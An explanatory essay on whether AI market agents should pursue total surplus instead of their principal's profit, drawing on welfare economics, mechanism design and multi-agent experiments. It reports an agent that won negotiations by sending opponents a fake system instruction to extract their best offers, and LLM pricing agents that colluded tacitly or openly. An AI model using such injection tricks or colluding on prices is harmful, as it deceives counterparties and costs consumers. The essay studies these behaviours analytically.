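# Net value creation as an objective for AI agents in markets

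## The question and the basic economics of a trade

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as setting prices, placing orders or negotiating contracts without a person approving each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Anyone who deploys such an agent must give it an objective, and the obvious choice is the principal's own gain, such as profit for a firm or a low price for a shopper. An agent that aims at net value creation instead succeeds when people as a whole gain more from its actions than those actions use up, regardless of who receives the difference. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares states of affairs by how well off people are in them, has the tools to measure this as a quantity. Whether a trading agent that pursued that quantity would behave well is a separate and more important question.

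Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone already use such agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Consumers have barely started using them. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. But agent orders are growing quickly from that small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across one payment-screening company's network of merchants, put agent orders that week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season.

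### A sale at $70

Suppose a buyer would pay at most $100 for an item (her willingness to pay) and the seller's cost is $40. This cost includes everything the seller gives up to supply the item, such as materials, hours of work and wear on machines, valued at what they would have been worth in their next best use.

They agree on $70. The buyer gets for $70 something she values at $100, and the $30 difference is her consumer surplus: willingness to pay minus price. The seller receives $70 for something that cost $40, and that $30 is producer surplus: price minus cost. Together they make a total surplus of $60. Writing v for the buyer's willingness to pay, c for the seller's cost and p for the price:

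total surplus = (v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price is subtracted from the buyer's gain and added to the seller's, so it cancels when the two are summed. The total is what the item is worth to the person who ends up with it minus what it took to supply.

| Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $55 | $5 | $60 |
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| $95 | $5 | $55 | $60 |
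| $110 | no sale | no sale | $0 |

The seller is $25 better off at a price of $95 than at $70, and the buyer is $25 worse off. Economists call this $25 a transfer, meaning a payment that moves surplus from one party to another without changing the total. A seller's agent that talks the price up from $70 to $95 earns its principal $25 but creates no value. The same is true of a buyer's agent that talks the price down from $70 to $45.

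Prices can still affect the total. At $110 the buyer walks away, and the entire $60 surplus is lost. Prices also determine who buys. Suppose a second buyer would pay at most $60 for an identical item, which also costs $40 to supply, and the seller has to post one price for both. At $60 both buy, the seller makes $40, and total surplus is $80. At $95 only the first buys, the seller makes $55, and total surplus falls to $60. A profit-maximising agent choosing between those two prices picks $95. The extra $35 it collects from the first buyer is a transfer, but the $20 surplus from the second sale is lost to everyone.

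A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A sale at either $70 or $95 is a Pareto improvement over no sale, though at $95 the buyer gains only $5. Changing the price from one to the other is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves either the buyer or the seller $25 worse off. A situation is Pareto efficient when no further Pareto improvement is possible. Sales at both prices are Pareto efficient, so anyone who prefers one needs another reason for preferring it.

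An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal and is not in the price. If making the item sends smoke over a neighbour's garden and does $25 of harm, the buyer and seller still gain $60 between them, but the gain to everyone is $35. The sale is also no longer a Pareto improvement, unless someone compensates the neighbour. If the smoke does $80 of harm, both traders would still be glad to make the sale, even though it leaves people $20 worse off in total.

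Net value creation puts these pieces together. It is total surplus with the agent's action minus total surplus without it, after counting externalities.

### When self-interest is enough

Economists have a reason to think that nobody needs to aim at the total. The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, which *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates, holds that under certain conditions every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone makes the trades they like best and supply matches demand. If those conditions held wherever AI agents trade, agents that cared only about their principals' gain would leave no mutually beneficial deal undone.

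The theorem's conditions are demanding. All parties must take prices as given, which the seller with two buyers did not. Every effect on outsiders must be priced, which rules out the smoke. People's preferences must be well defined, and the theorem assumes that the market doesn't shape them. Perrier adds the usually unstated condition that whoever makes the choice is also the one whose welfare counts. When an AI agent chooses for a principal, the chooser and the beneficiary are different. The paper defines the resulting divergence as the agent's objective minus the principal's welfare, with both on a common scale.

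*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how a market is affected when agents misread their principals' tastes. A principal whose agent makes this mistake ends up with the wrong goods, as if she had made the mistake herself. In a large market, independent errors that average out to zero do not change prices. But errors in the same direction, for instance because many agents favour one marketplace, can make prices a less accurate reflection of what people want, which misleads everyone else in the market too.

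Bargaining is further from the theorem's assumptions, because there is no given price for the parties to accept. People can often get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for one than they are, and they can make a software agent about as stubborn as they like. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. If both sides choose stubbornness, the agents may fail to agree on any price between $40 and $100, which would lose the $60 surplus.

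MIT Sloan researchers ran an international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, without regard to fairness. Its counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value even for itself. A warmer agent, instructed to build rapport and then extract all the value it could, did well at both creating and claiming value. These two results suggest that self-interest can discourage agents from wrecking deals. But another high performer sent its opponents a fake system instruction that tricked them into revealing their best and final offers, and it did especially well at claiming value. Learning the other side's limit this way moves the price towards that limit. In the $70 sale, this would only transfer money from one side to the other, yet an agent with a profit goal earns as much from it as from an honest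 improvement.

### The appeal of a single number

An agent scored on surplus would gain nothing from that trick, which is much of the goal's appeal. Surplus is measured in money, so a freight contract and a software licence can be compared on the same scale. An agent raises it by getting an item to someone who values it more, or by supplying something better, minus the cost of any material, labour or electricity the agent uses. Cutting the cost of supplying an item from $40 to $30 adds $10 of surplus, but bullying the supplier into accepting a price $10 lower adds none.

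Markets already do a rough version of this bookkeeping. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, calls the market a "highly imperfect value attribution machine" in remarks that Cowen (2026) published in *The economics of agents*. He expects personal agents to improve it. Firms now profit from customers' inattention, for example by adding overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. This is harder to do when a buyer's agent researches every purchase at length, so making a better product should pay more. Collison says much of this depends on the agents being on the consumer's side. The economist Tyler Cowen adds that suppliers will try to use agents to collude on prices, and that collusion could arise without the merchants intending it. An agent that pursued total surplus would have no motive to join in, since a higher price does not itself add to total surplus and every lost sale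 reduces it.

Collison forecasts how markets will change but does not propose total surplus as the agents' goal. Two published proposals come closer to doing so. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value as the difference something makes to people's lasting capability to flourish, with attention to who benefits. Like net value creation, this definition compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and Ruan also separates creating value from capturing it. But Ruan treats price, profit and GDP (a country's measured output) as only partial signals of value. Ruan also keeps several dimensions of flourishing separate and does not let a gain on one make up for a loss past a critical threshold on another, whereas a single sum in dollars allows such offsetting.

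The other proposal changes the market around the agent rather than the agent's goal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests auctions that divide resources fairly among agents, and "mission economies" that coordinate agents around a collective aim. Neither paper goes as far as saying that each agent should itself maximise total surplus, net of externalities. That objective is also hard to reconcile with the agent's duty to its principal, who may be the buyer paying $95. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

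### Four tests

The strong version has to cope with four difficulties, and the $70 sale contains all of them.

A trade can harm people who are not party to it. Smoke drifting over a garden is an easy case because there is one source and one neighbour. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives a harder one. AI makes tailored job applications almost effortless to write, so each applicant gains by sending more of them, and employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. No single application does noticeable damage, so an agent that counts only large and visible harms would send them all. The usual remedy in economics is to charge people for the harm they do to others. Shahidi and colleagues see "pay-per-crawl", a Cloudflare feature that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their pages, as an application of this idea. Where no such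 charge exists, the agent itself has to estimate the size of the harm.

The total also leaves out distribution. It is $60 whether the price is $70 or $95, but few people would be indifferent between the two prices if the buyer were poor and the seller rich. AI agents may make this issue more pressing. If a buyer's agent reveals what she would pay, the seller can charge her $99, and the total stays the same. Shahidi and colleagues expect personalised prices of this kind to bring some gains in efficiency, but efficiency does not determine who receives them. Waldmann (2014), in *Welfare Economics*, also questions whether the two sides' gains can be added together. He argues that the dollar values which measure how strongly one person prefers something are not commensurable with another person's, at least until the dollars actually change hands. On that view, adding the buyer's $30 to the seller's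 $30 is a moral judgement.

The $100 is what the buyer would give up for the item, which may differ from how much the item benefits her. Waldmann separates utility, a device for predicting what people choose, from welfare, a claim about what is good for them. If someone reliably picks a chocolate bar over a banana, we learn about her utility. The further claim that the chocolate makes her better off depends on a liberal philosophical position, which Waldmann mostly shares but considers contestable, especially when the choice damages her health. An incompetent agent can widen the gap between what the buyer would give up and how much she benefits. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that when the card network Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips led to a purchase, or even a suggestion,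 that suited the shopper. An agent that is too persuasive can also widen the gap. If a seller's agent talks the buyer into valuing the same item at $150, the surplus on paper rises from $60 to $110 without the item getting any better.

The last difficulty is measuring the surplus. In the example, only the $70 price appears on an invoice. The buyer's $100 value and the seller's $40 cost are private, and both parties have reason to misstate them, since a buyer who seems less keen or a seller who seems to have higher costs gets a better price. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information for this reason. An agent with a surplus goal would therefore have to estimate both figures, and someone would have to check the estimates. The people who set the goal also can't simply trust that the agent has adopted it. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI system's reward to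 writing a contract, which always leaves something out, and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". If an agent reports $60 of surplus, a principal who sees only the $70 invoice cannot tell whether it actually created $60 or only $5.

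## Value created, value added and profit

To check an agent's claim that it created $60 of value, people first have to decide what the figure should measure. Accountants, economists and business strategists each have a quantity that could be called "value", and these quantities differ even for a single sale at $70.

The seller's profit on that sale is $30, the same as its producer surplus. Accountants would usually report a higher profit because they leave out part of the $40 cost, such as the return the owner's money could have earned elsewhere.

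In accounting, value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from other firms. Suppose the seller's $40 cost consists of $15 for materials, which a supplier sells at cost, and $25 in wages. The seller's value added is $70 − $15 = $55. This includes wages because statisticians use value added to add up people's incomes. Total surplus counts wages as a cost.

This makes value added a poor target for an agent. If the agent finds a way to do the work with $10 less labour, total surplus rises from $60 to $70, but value added stays at $55. If it instead has staff spend $18 worth of time making the materials that used to cost $15, value added rises to $70 while total surplus falls to $57. An agent scored on value added would do the second and has no reason to do the first. (Both surplus figures assume that the workers could earn the same wage elsewhere. If they would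 otherwise be unemployed, their time costs society less, and the two measures move closer together.)

Marginal contribution is the gain that would disappear if one participant did. Leaving harm to outsiders aside for now, write W(N) for the largest total surplus that a group N can make by trading among themselves. The marginal contribution of participant i is then

W(N) − W(N without i)

If nobody else can supply the item, the seller's contribution is the full $60. If a rival could supply it at a cost of $50, the surplus from the seller's deal is still $60. But without the seller, the buyer would have bought from the rival for a surplus of $50, so the seller's contribution is only $10.

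| Measure | No rival, price $70 | No rival, price $95 | Rival with a cost of $50, price $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $30 | $55 | $10 |
| Accounting value added | $55 | $80 | $35 |
| Total surplus | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Marginal contribution | $60 | $60 | $10 |

The price in the last column is $50 because the rival would gladly sell for anything above that.

Net value creation compares total surplus with and without the agent's action, so it belongs with the bottom row. It is easy to confuse with the surplus on the deals an agent closes. Suppose the agent's principal has a cost of $55, and the agent wins the sale from the rival whose cost is $50 by writing a better advertisement. An agent scored on the surplus of its deals would be credited with $45. But the rival's sale would have produced a surplus of $50, so total surplus is $5 lower than if the agent had done nothing.

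Adam Brandenburger and Harborne Stuart applied the same calculation to business strategy in *Value-based Business Strategy* (1996). They call a firm's marginal contribution its "added value", which is easily confused with the accountants' term. When everyone is free to bargain with everyone else, they argue, no firm can get more than its added value, because the others would do better by dealing without it. In the example with the rival, the seller can get at most $10, so the buyer gets at least $50. But added value is only the most a firm can get. With no rival, buyer and seller each have an added value of $60 and there is only $60 to share, so bargaining decides how they split it. MacDonald and Ryall, in *How do value creation and competition determine whether a firm appropriates value?*, derive the condition under which competition guarantees a firm some of the value. A second buyer willing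 to pay $90 would meet that condition here, since the seller could then refuse any price below $90.

### Paying participants their contribution

If an organiser could pay everyone exactly their marginal contribution, self-interest and the common good would point the same way. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which three economists developed in papers of 1961, 1971 and 1973, does this. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, with costs as negative numbers. The organiser picks the outcome x with the highest reported total, and participant i pays

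payment = W(N without i) − [W(N) − vᵢ(x)]

where vᵢ(x) is what the outcome is worth to i. The first term is what the others would have gained in i's absence, and the bracket is what they gain with i there. The payment is therefore the cost that i's presence imposes on everyone else. Subtracting it from vᵢ(x) leaves i with a payoff of W(N) − W(N without i), its marginal contribution.

The same algebra gives each participant a reason to report truthfully. Participant i cannot influence W(N without i), because the organiser computes it from the others' reports. Participant i can only affect the choice of outcome, and its payoff is highest when that outcome maximises the sum of its own true value and the values the others report. If i reports truthfully, the organiser chooses that outcome.

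The second-price auction is the simplest case. Three bidders value an item at $100, $80 and $60. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, $80, which is the item's value to the bidder she displaced. She gains $20, and her marginal contribution is $100 − $80 = $20. Bidding $85 would change nothing, and bidding $75 would lose her the item and the $20. If the $80 bidder bid $101, he would win, pay $100 and lose $20. When sellers compete, the one with the lowest asking price wins and receives the second-lowest asking price. The $40 seller would receive $50 and keep $10.

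The mechanism runs short of money when both sides have private information. In the example with the rival, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $50, so the organiser is $10 short. Without the rival, the buyer still pays $40 but the seller receives $100, so the organiser has to find $60 to support a trade that creates $60. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, call this need for outside funding the mechanism's one drawback. A better design cannot remove it, because other economists have proved that any efficient mechanism that rewards honesty must belong to this family. The shortfall does disappear if a second seller also has a cost of $40. The buyer then pays $40 and the seller receives $40, as in an ordinary competitive market.

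*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus its computing costs. Most recent proposals for such markets use second-price or Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rules, but the paper examines the simpler first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. Agents then bid less than their true value to leave themselves a profit, so the agent with the highest value sometimes loses. In the worst case, the market achieves about 63% of the highest possible total value. The guarantee rises to about 82% if a second agent's value is always at least half the expected top value, and losses in simulations were often much smaller. This total is narrower than total surplus because the model leaves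 out externalities and assumes that users pay exactly what the answer is worth, so they gain nothing.

### The same formula in machine learning

Computer scientists arrived at marginal contribution from a different problem, how to reward many learning programs that share one goal. Rewarding each program with the overall result aligns its reward with that goal, but with a thousand programs it is hard to tell from the result how much any one of them contributed. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each program with the overall result minus the result with that program's effects set to zero, roughly as if it "had never existed". They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. Researchers now usually call such rewards difference rewards, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes the general form as replacing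 one agent's action with a fixed default.

These rewards have two advantages. Tumer and Wolpert state in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that any reward of the form "overall result minus a term the agent cannot affect" is aligned, meaning that whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the overall result. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' behaviour, so each agent learns more easily from its own reward. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), which applies the idea to traffic on computer networks, they point out that a shared reward would require every router to have the throughput of the entire network at every step.

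An agent choosing between actions therefore makes the same choice whether its score is total surplus for everyone or its own marginal contribution. The two scores differ in how much credit they give the agent and how clearly they show its own effect. A score based on the agent's own successes is not equivalent to either, as Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. In their example, two language models answer a question, and a router passes on the first model's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, the first model contributes nothing, because the second model's answer would have been correct without it. Yet a rule that rewards only the selected model gives the first model 0.8 on average. If the first model is wrong and the second is right, the first model's contribution is −0.8, but its reward is zero.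 In every case, the model's reward equals its contribution plus what it takes from its competitor. Scoring an agent on the deals it closes has the same flaw, because it also credits the agent with what it takes from competitors.

Training experiments modestly support contribution-based rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong trained language models on school maths problems and found that nine agents learned faster with a contribution reward than with a shared one. With three agents, they found no clear difference. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes the reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. They rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the pair's result and the result the Solver got alone. On a standard set of maths problems, this beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage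 points across four models. With another training algorithm, however, one model's score fell from 87% to 84.4%. Both studies used tasks with an answer key, which markets don't have.

### What happens in the agent's absence

Li and colleagues could not calculate a matching contribution for the Solver, because a team without a Solver produces no answer. Markets have the same problem with complementary goods. Suppose one firm makes a camera body for $20 and another makes the only lens that fits it, also for $20. A buyer would pay $100 for the pair and nothing for either part alone. Total surplus is $60, but it falls to zero if the buyer or either firm drops out, so each has a marginal contribution of $60, and the three contributions sum to $180. If both firms' agents accurately reported their contributions to a regulator, the regulator would count $120 of surplus from a trade that created $60.

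Substitutes produce the opposite error. If two sellers could each supply the item for $40, each contributes zero, because the other could replace it. If one seller's agent withdrew its principal from the market for that reason, it would do no harm, but if both agents did so, the buyer could not get the item from either.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group once agents interact. A contribution has to be measured relative to who else is already there. The lens adds nothing if there is no camera body and $60 if there is one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes the Shapley value as a generalisation of difference rewards. The Shapley value averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the group could assemble. It would give the buyer and the two camera firms $20 each, which adds up to the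 $60 they create together. But $20 is the wrong number for deciding whether the lens maker should stay in business, because $60 would be lost if it left.

Even after the group is settled, someone has to decide what "without the agent" means. Ben-Gal and Tong compare running the system with the agent deleted and replacing the agent's action with its average behaviour, which gives it credit only for doing better than usual. A business can make other comparisons. If a human salesperson would have closed the same $70 sale with $3 worth of time, and the AI agent used $0.50 of computing, the agent's contribution is $2.50. If the customer would otherwise have gone without, the contribution is nearly $60, so a vendor selling the agent has an interest in using this second comparison.

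An agent could also manipulate the comparison. Suppose it drives the $50 rival out of business and then makes its usual sale. Its measured contribution rises from $10 to $60, although the buyer gets no more than before and may well pay more. Tumer and Wolpert's alignment result excludes this case by requiring that the agent cannot affect the subtracted term. A market agent that acts repeatedly can nearly always affect that term, so whoever scores it should fix the comparison as of a date before the agent started.

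### When profit equals contribution

This bookkeeping would be unnecessary if profit already tracked contribution. The first welfare theorem is the usual place to look for such a result. Kenneth Arrow proved it in 1951, as Peter Hammond recounts in *Irreducible Economies*. If some rearrangement of a competitive equilibrium made one person better off and nobody worse off, that person would be getting goods she could not afford at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else would be getting goods that cost at least as much as what they chose, since otherwise they could have bought them and spent the change on something else. The rearrangement would therefore be worth more in total at equilibrium prices than what the economy now supplies. But firms already choose the production worth most at those prices, so nobody can supply it.

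The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly. When one fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that markets are efficient, but Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) warns against treating the failure as proof that they are inefficient.

The theorem also implies less about profit than people often assume. It assumes that firms take prices as given, and it shows that prices reflect the value of the last unit sold. A firm's contribution, however, is the value of all its units, compared with a world without the firm. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid instant camera. If Land, as the sole producer, had made every camera at the same cost and taken the price as given, he would have earned zero profit, even though nobody would have had an instant camera without him. His profit would therefore not have shown whether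 the firm was worth having.

Makowski and Ostroy argue that profit equals contribution under a stronger kind of competition, in which every trader faces rivals who are perfect substitutes. If a firm left its customers better off than their next best option, they would lose if it disappeared, and the firm could have charged more. If its customers have an equally good alternative, the firm must already receive all the value it adds. Economists call this full appropriation. For example, when the $40 seller with a $50 rival charges $50, the buyer does equally well with either, and the seller's $10 profit equals its contribution.

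Makowski and Ostroy (1995), in *Appropriation and Efficiency*, built a new version of the first welfare theorem on this idea. Unlike the standard theorem, it allows firms to set prices and invent products. An inventor who can make only one of two products, and who would receive the full social gain from either, will choose the better one. But according to *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, innovators in a competitive market capture only part of the surplus they create. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the social gains from new technology. An agent that chose research projects by expected profit might therefore not choose the most valuable one, because profit can be a small fraction of a project's social value.

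The 1995 theorem also needs an assumption that Makowski and Ostroy call noncomplementarity, and the camera example shows why. If neither the body nor the lens is being made, a firm that enters alone to make either one contributes nothing. Because each firm would receive exactly its contribution, both stay out and $60 is lost. Giving both firms' agents a net value goal would not fix this by itself, because entering alone would still create no value, so the agents would also have to plan together.

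In *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Michael Jensen (2001) turns the welfare theorem into advice for managers. He argues that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour needs a single objective. He rejects telling managers to serve customers, workers and the community all at once, because this leaves managers no way to make trade-offs and owners no way to hold them to account. Instead, he argues that managers should maximise the firm's total market value. He says two centuries of economics imply that this maximises social welfare "in the absence of externalities and monopoly" and when all goods have a price.

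The first half of this argument, that there should be a single objective, applies with some force to AI agents. An agent given five goals, but not told how to weigh them against each other, will still weigh them somehow, and its principal may not know how. But total surplus is also a single number, so the need for one objective does not favour profit over surplus. Profit's advantage is that it appears in the accounts and surplus doesn't. Jensen's claim about social welfare holds only under the conditions he lists, so the case for a profit goal depends on how far real markets depart from them.

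### Where profit and contribution part

*Market power.* The seller who had to post one price for two buyers makes more profit at $95 than at $60, but the higher price reduces the total value created. The problem is this loss of value, not excessive profit, since the seller earns less than it contributes at either price. AI sellers that collude can gain this power jointly. If the seller could charge each buyer her own maximum, it would serve both and earn $80, its full contribution. The most profitable choice would then also be the efficient one, but the buyers would get nothing.

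*Business stealing.* A firm that enters a market takes some of its sales from existing firms, and their lost profit does not appear in its accounts. Suppose the $50 rival is selling at $70 when a new firm arrives. Each sale costs the newcomer $40 to supply, plus $15 in set-up costs. It undercuts the rival at $69 and makes a profit of $14. The buyer gains $1 and the rival loses $20, so the three together are $5 worse off. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston (1986) analysed markets for identical products with set-up costs, where prices stay above the cost of an extra unit and each entrant reduces the sales of the others. Free entry in these markets tends to bring in more firms than is best for society, and never falls short of the best number by more than one firm.

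Their result can reverse when products differ. A newcomer with a different product cannot charge customers for all the value they get from the extra choice, so too few firms may enter. This is why "do not take business from rivals" would be a bad rule for an agent. If an agent can serve a customer for $40 and a rival's cost is $50, taking the sale creates $10, and an economy where nobody did this would stagnate. The agent has to compare its own costs, including set-up, with the rival's, which it rarely knows.

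*Races for information.* Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) distinguishes discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden from learning early what everyone will soon know. Suppose a trader finds out one second before the market that a share price will rise from $70 to $80. She buys at $70 from someone who would otherwise have sold at $80 a second later. She gains $10 and the seller loses $10, so whatever she spent to get the news first is a net loss. Early knowledge can be useful when people still have time to act on it, as when a farmer hears that frost is coming, but one second is too short to change what anyone produces.

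Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) measured such races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data omit, so the researchers could identify the losers of each race as well as the winners. For a typical share in the FTSE 100 index, a race occurred about once a minute. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. An average race was worth only about half of the smallest allowed price step, but the estimated worldwide total for shares is around $5 billion a year.

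Most of that $5 billion prize is a transfer. The social loss is whatever firms spend on programmers and faster cables and chips to win it, along with any trades that investors give up because trading costs more. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Without the winner of a race, another firm would have made the same trade a few millionths of a second later, so the winner's extra speed adds almost no value, however much the firm earned.

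People also spend real resources on getting transfers, for example by lobbying for a licence that keeps competitors out. Gordon Tullock described this waste in 1967, and Anne Krueger named it rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She estimated that the privileges Indian firms and individuals were competing for were worth about 7% of national income in 1964. Not all of that was waste, since somebody receives the privileges.

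A simple model by Tullock shows how much contenders might spend to win a prize. Each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With a prize of R and n identical contenders, each does best by spending R(n − 1)/n². Two contenders for a $1,000 prize would spend $250 each, which is half the prize's value in total. Ten would spend $90 each, or $900 in total.

AI agents can write submissions, complaints and legal threats very cheaply, but in Tullock's model this doesn't reduce the waste. If the cost of a page halves for everyone, each contender submits twice as many pages, spends the same money and has the same chance of winning. The people who have to read the pages are worse off, and the model leaves out their losses. The AI-written job applications that Shahidi and colleagues describe work in much the same way when they differ only in polish. An agent with a net value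 goal would stay out of such contests unless its principal deserved the prize more than the other contenders did, but every principal is likely to believe that they deserve it most.

### When an AI agent does the choosing

The gaps described so far would exist even if people did all their own trading. Perrier gives seven conditions for the first welfare theorem to hold when AI agents choose for people. Two are familiar ones, that everyone takes prices as given and that people can always be made a little better off by having slightly more of something. The rules must also settle in advance whose welfare counts, because some future AI systems might themselves have interests. Rights that affect people's welfare, such as control over their own choices, must have a price or legal protection. Buyers must be able to verify the origin and quality of what they buy, and who is liable for it. Nobody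 may manipulate another person's beliefs or tastes without compensation or regulation. And each agent must either share its principal's objective or face a charge that makes it choose as if it did.

Perrier illustrates the verification condition with certificates of authenticity. If AI can produce convincing fakes, real and fake certificates sell at the same price, and the market clears without buyers getting what they think they are paying for. Perrier's example of manipulation is a firm that sells a cheap service while reshaping its users' attention and preferences, which harms them in a way the price doesn't reflect.

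On the last condition Perrier also derives a limit to the damage. Let D be the agent's score minus the principal's welfare, as before. If the agent picks the option with the highest score, then

principal's loss ≤ D(chosen option) − D(best option) ≤ 2 × the largest possible error

Suppose a shopper would gain $40 from one laptop and $32 from another, after paying for them. Her agent estimates these gains at $36 and $37, so it buys the second laptop and she loses $8. The agent's errors were −$4 and +$5, and the loss can't exceed the $9 difference between them. If each error is at most $5 in either direction, she can't lose more than $10 on a purchase. This limit helps only if someone knows how large the errors can get. Errors also accumulate when an agent hires another agent, which hires a third. The final error is the sum of the errors at each step, and nothing ensures that they cancel.

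An agent with a net value goal would fail this condition by design, because it aims to maximize everyone's surplus while its principal cares mainly about her own. The conflict disappears when prices equal everything society gives up to supply the goods. If this is true of a laptop, the shopper's value minus the price is also the net value of the purchase, so a loyal agent and a public-spirited one would buy the same machine. They can disagree when the price differs from that amount, for example because it omits pollution from the factory or includes a monopoly mark-up. The public-spirited agent then has to estimate what society gives up, because the price no longer measures it.

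## Experiments with AI agents given profit or efficiency goals

Firms are likely to give their agents a profit goal, and researchers have used simulated markets to study how language models behave when given one. One experiment has also given agents a goal very close to total surplus, in a market where cheating is profitable.

### Collusion without an agreement

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market with two sellers and had GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 periods. After every period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could write plans for its next turn. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody told them that the rival was an AI. Their main instruction was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run".

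When two sellers compete, prices normally settle where neither could earn more that period by changing its own price alone. The agents' prices ended up above this level, and how far above depended on the wording of their instructions. One version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". Another pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The first version led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to combined profits close to those of a monopolist owning both firms. Agents given the first version also agreed, when the researchers asked them, that a lower price sells more, so the extra fact in the second version doesn't explain the difference. Neither version mentions collusion, so a regulator who read the instructions would find nothing to object to.

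The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the next step again. This increased the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, though these cuts faded over several periods. A seller that expects this response has less to gain from undercutting, so prices can stay high without any agreement. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

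Only part of what buyers lose this way goes to the sellers. In the paper's demand formula, with a unit cost of $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level costs buyers about $39 per period for every 100 potential customers. The sellers gain about $23 of this, and the other $16 is lost surplus from sales that no longer happen.

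By the same formula, total surplus in this market is highest when both sellers charge $1, exactly their cost. Agents with a surplus goal would therefore give up the sellers' entire $45 profit to raise total surplus by only about $1.50 above its level under ordinary competition, so few firms would want to use them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight sellers. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In a one-round game, competition should push prices down to about 10, because rivals have a reason to slightly undercut any higher price. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

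Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic classes this as collusion, although matching alone would not prove it, since sellers who had competed down to 10 would also match. It also observes that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can eliminate competition. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

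### A year with a vending machine

The agents in those games control only a price. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests for one simulated year. Andon Labs instructs it to maximise profit and tells it that only the money in its account at the end of the year will count. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

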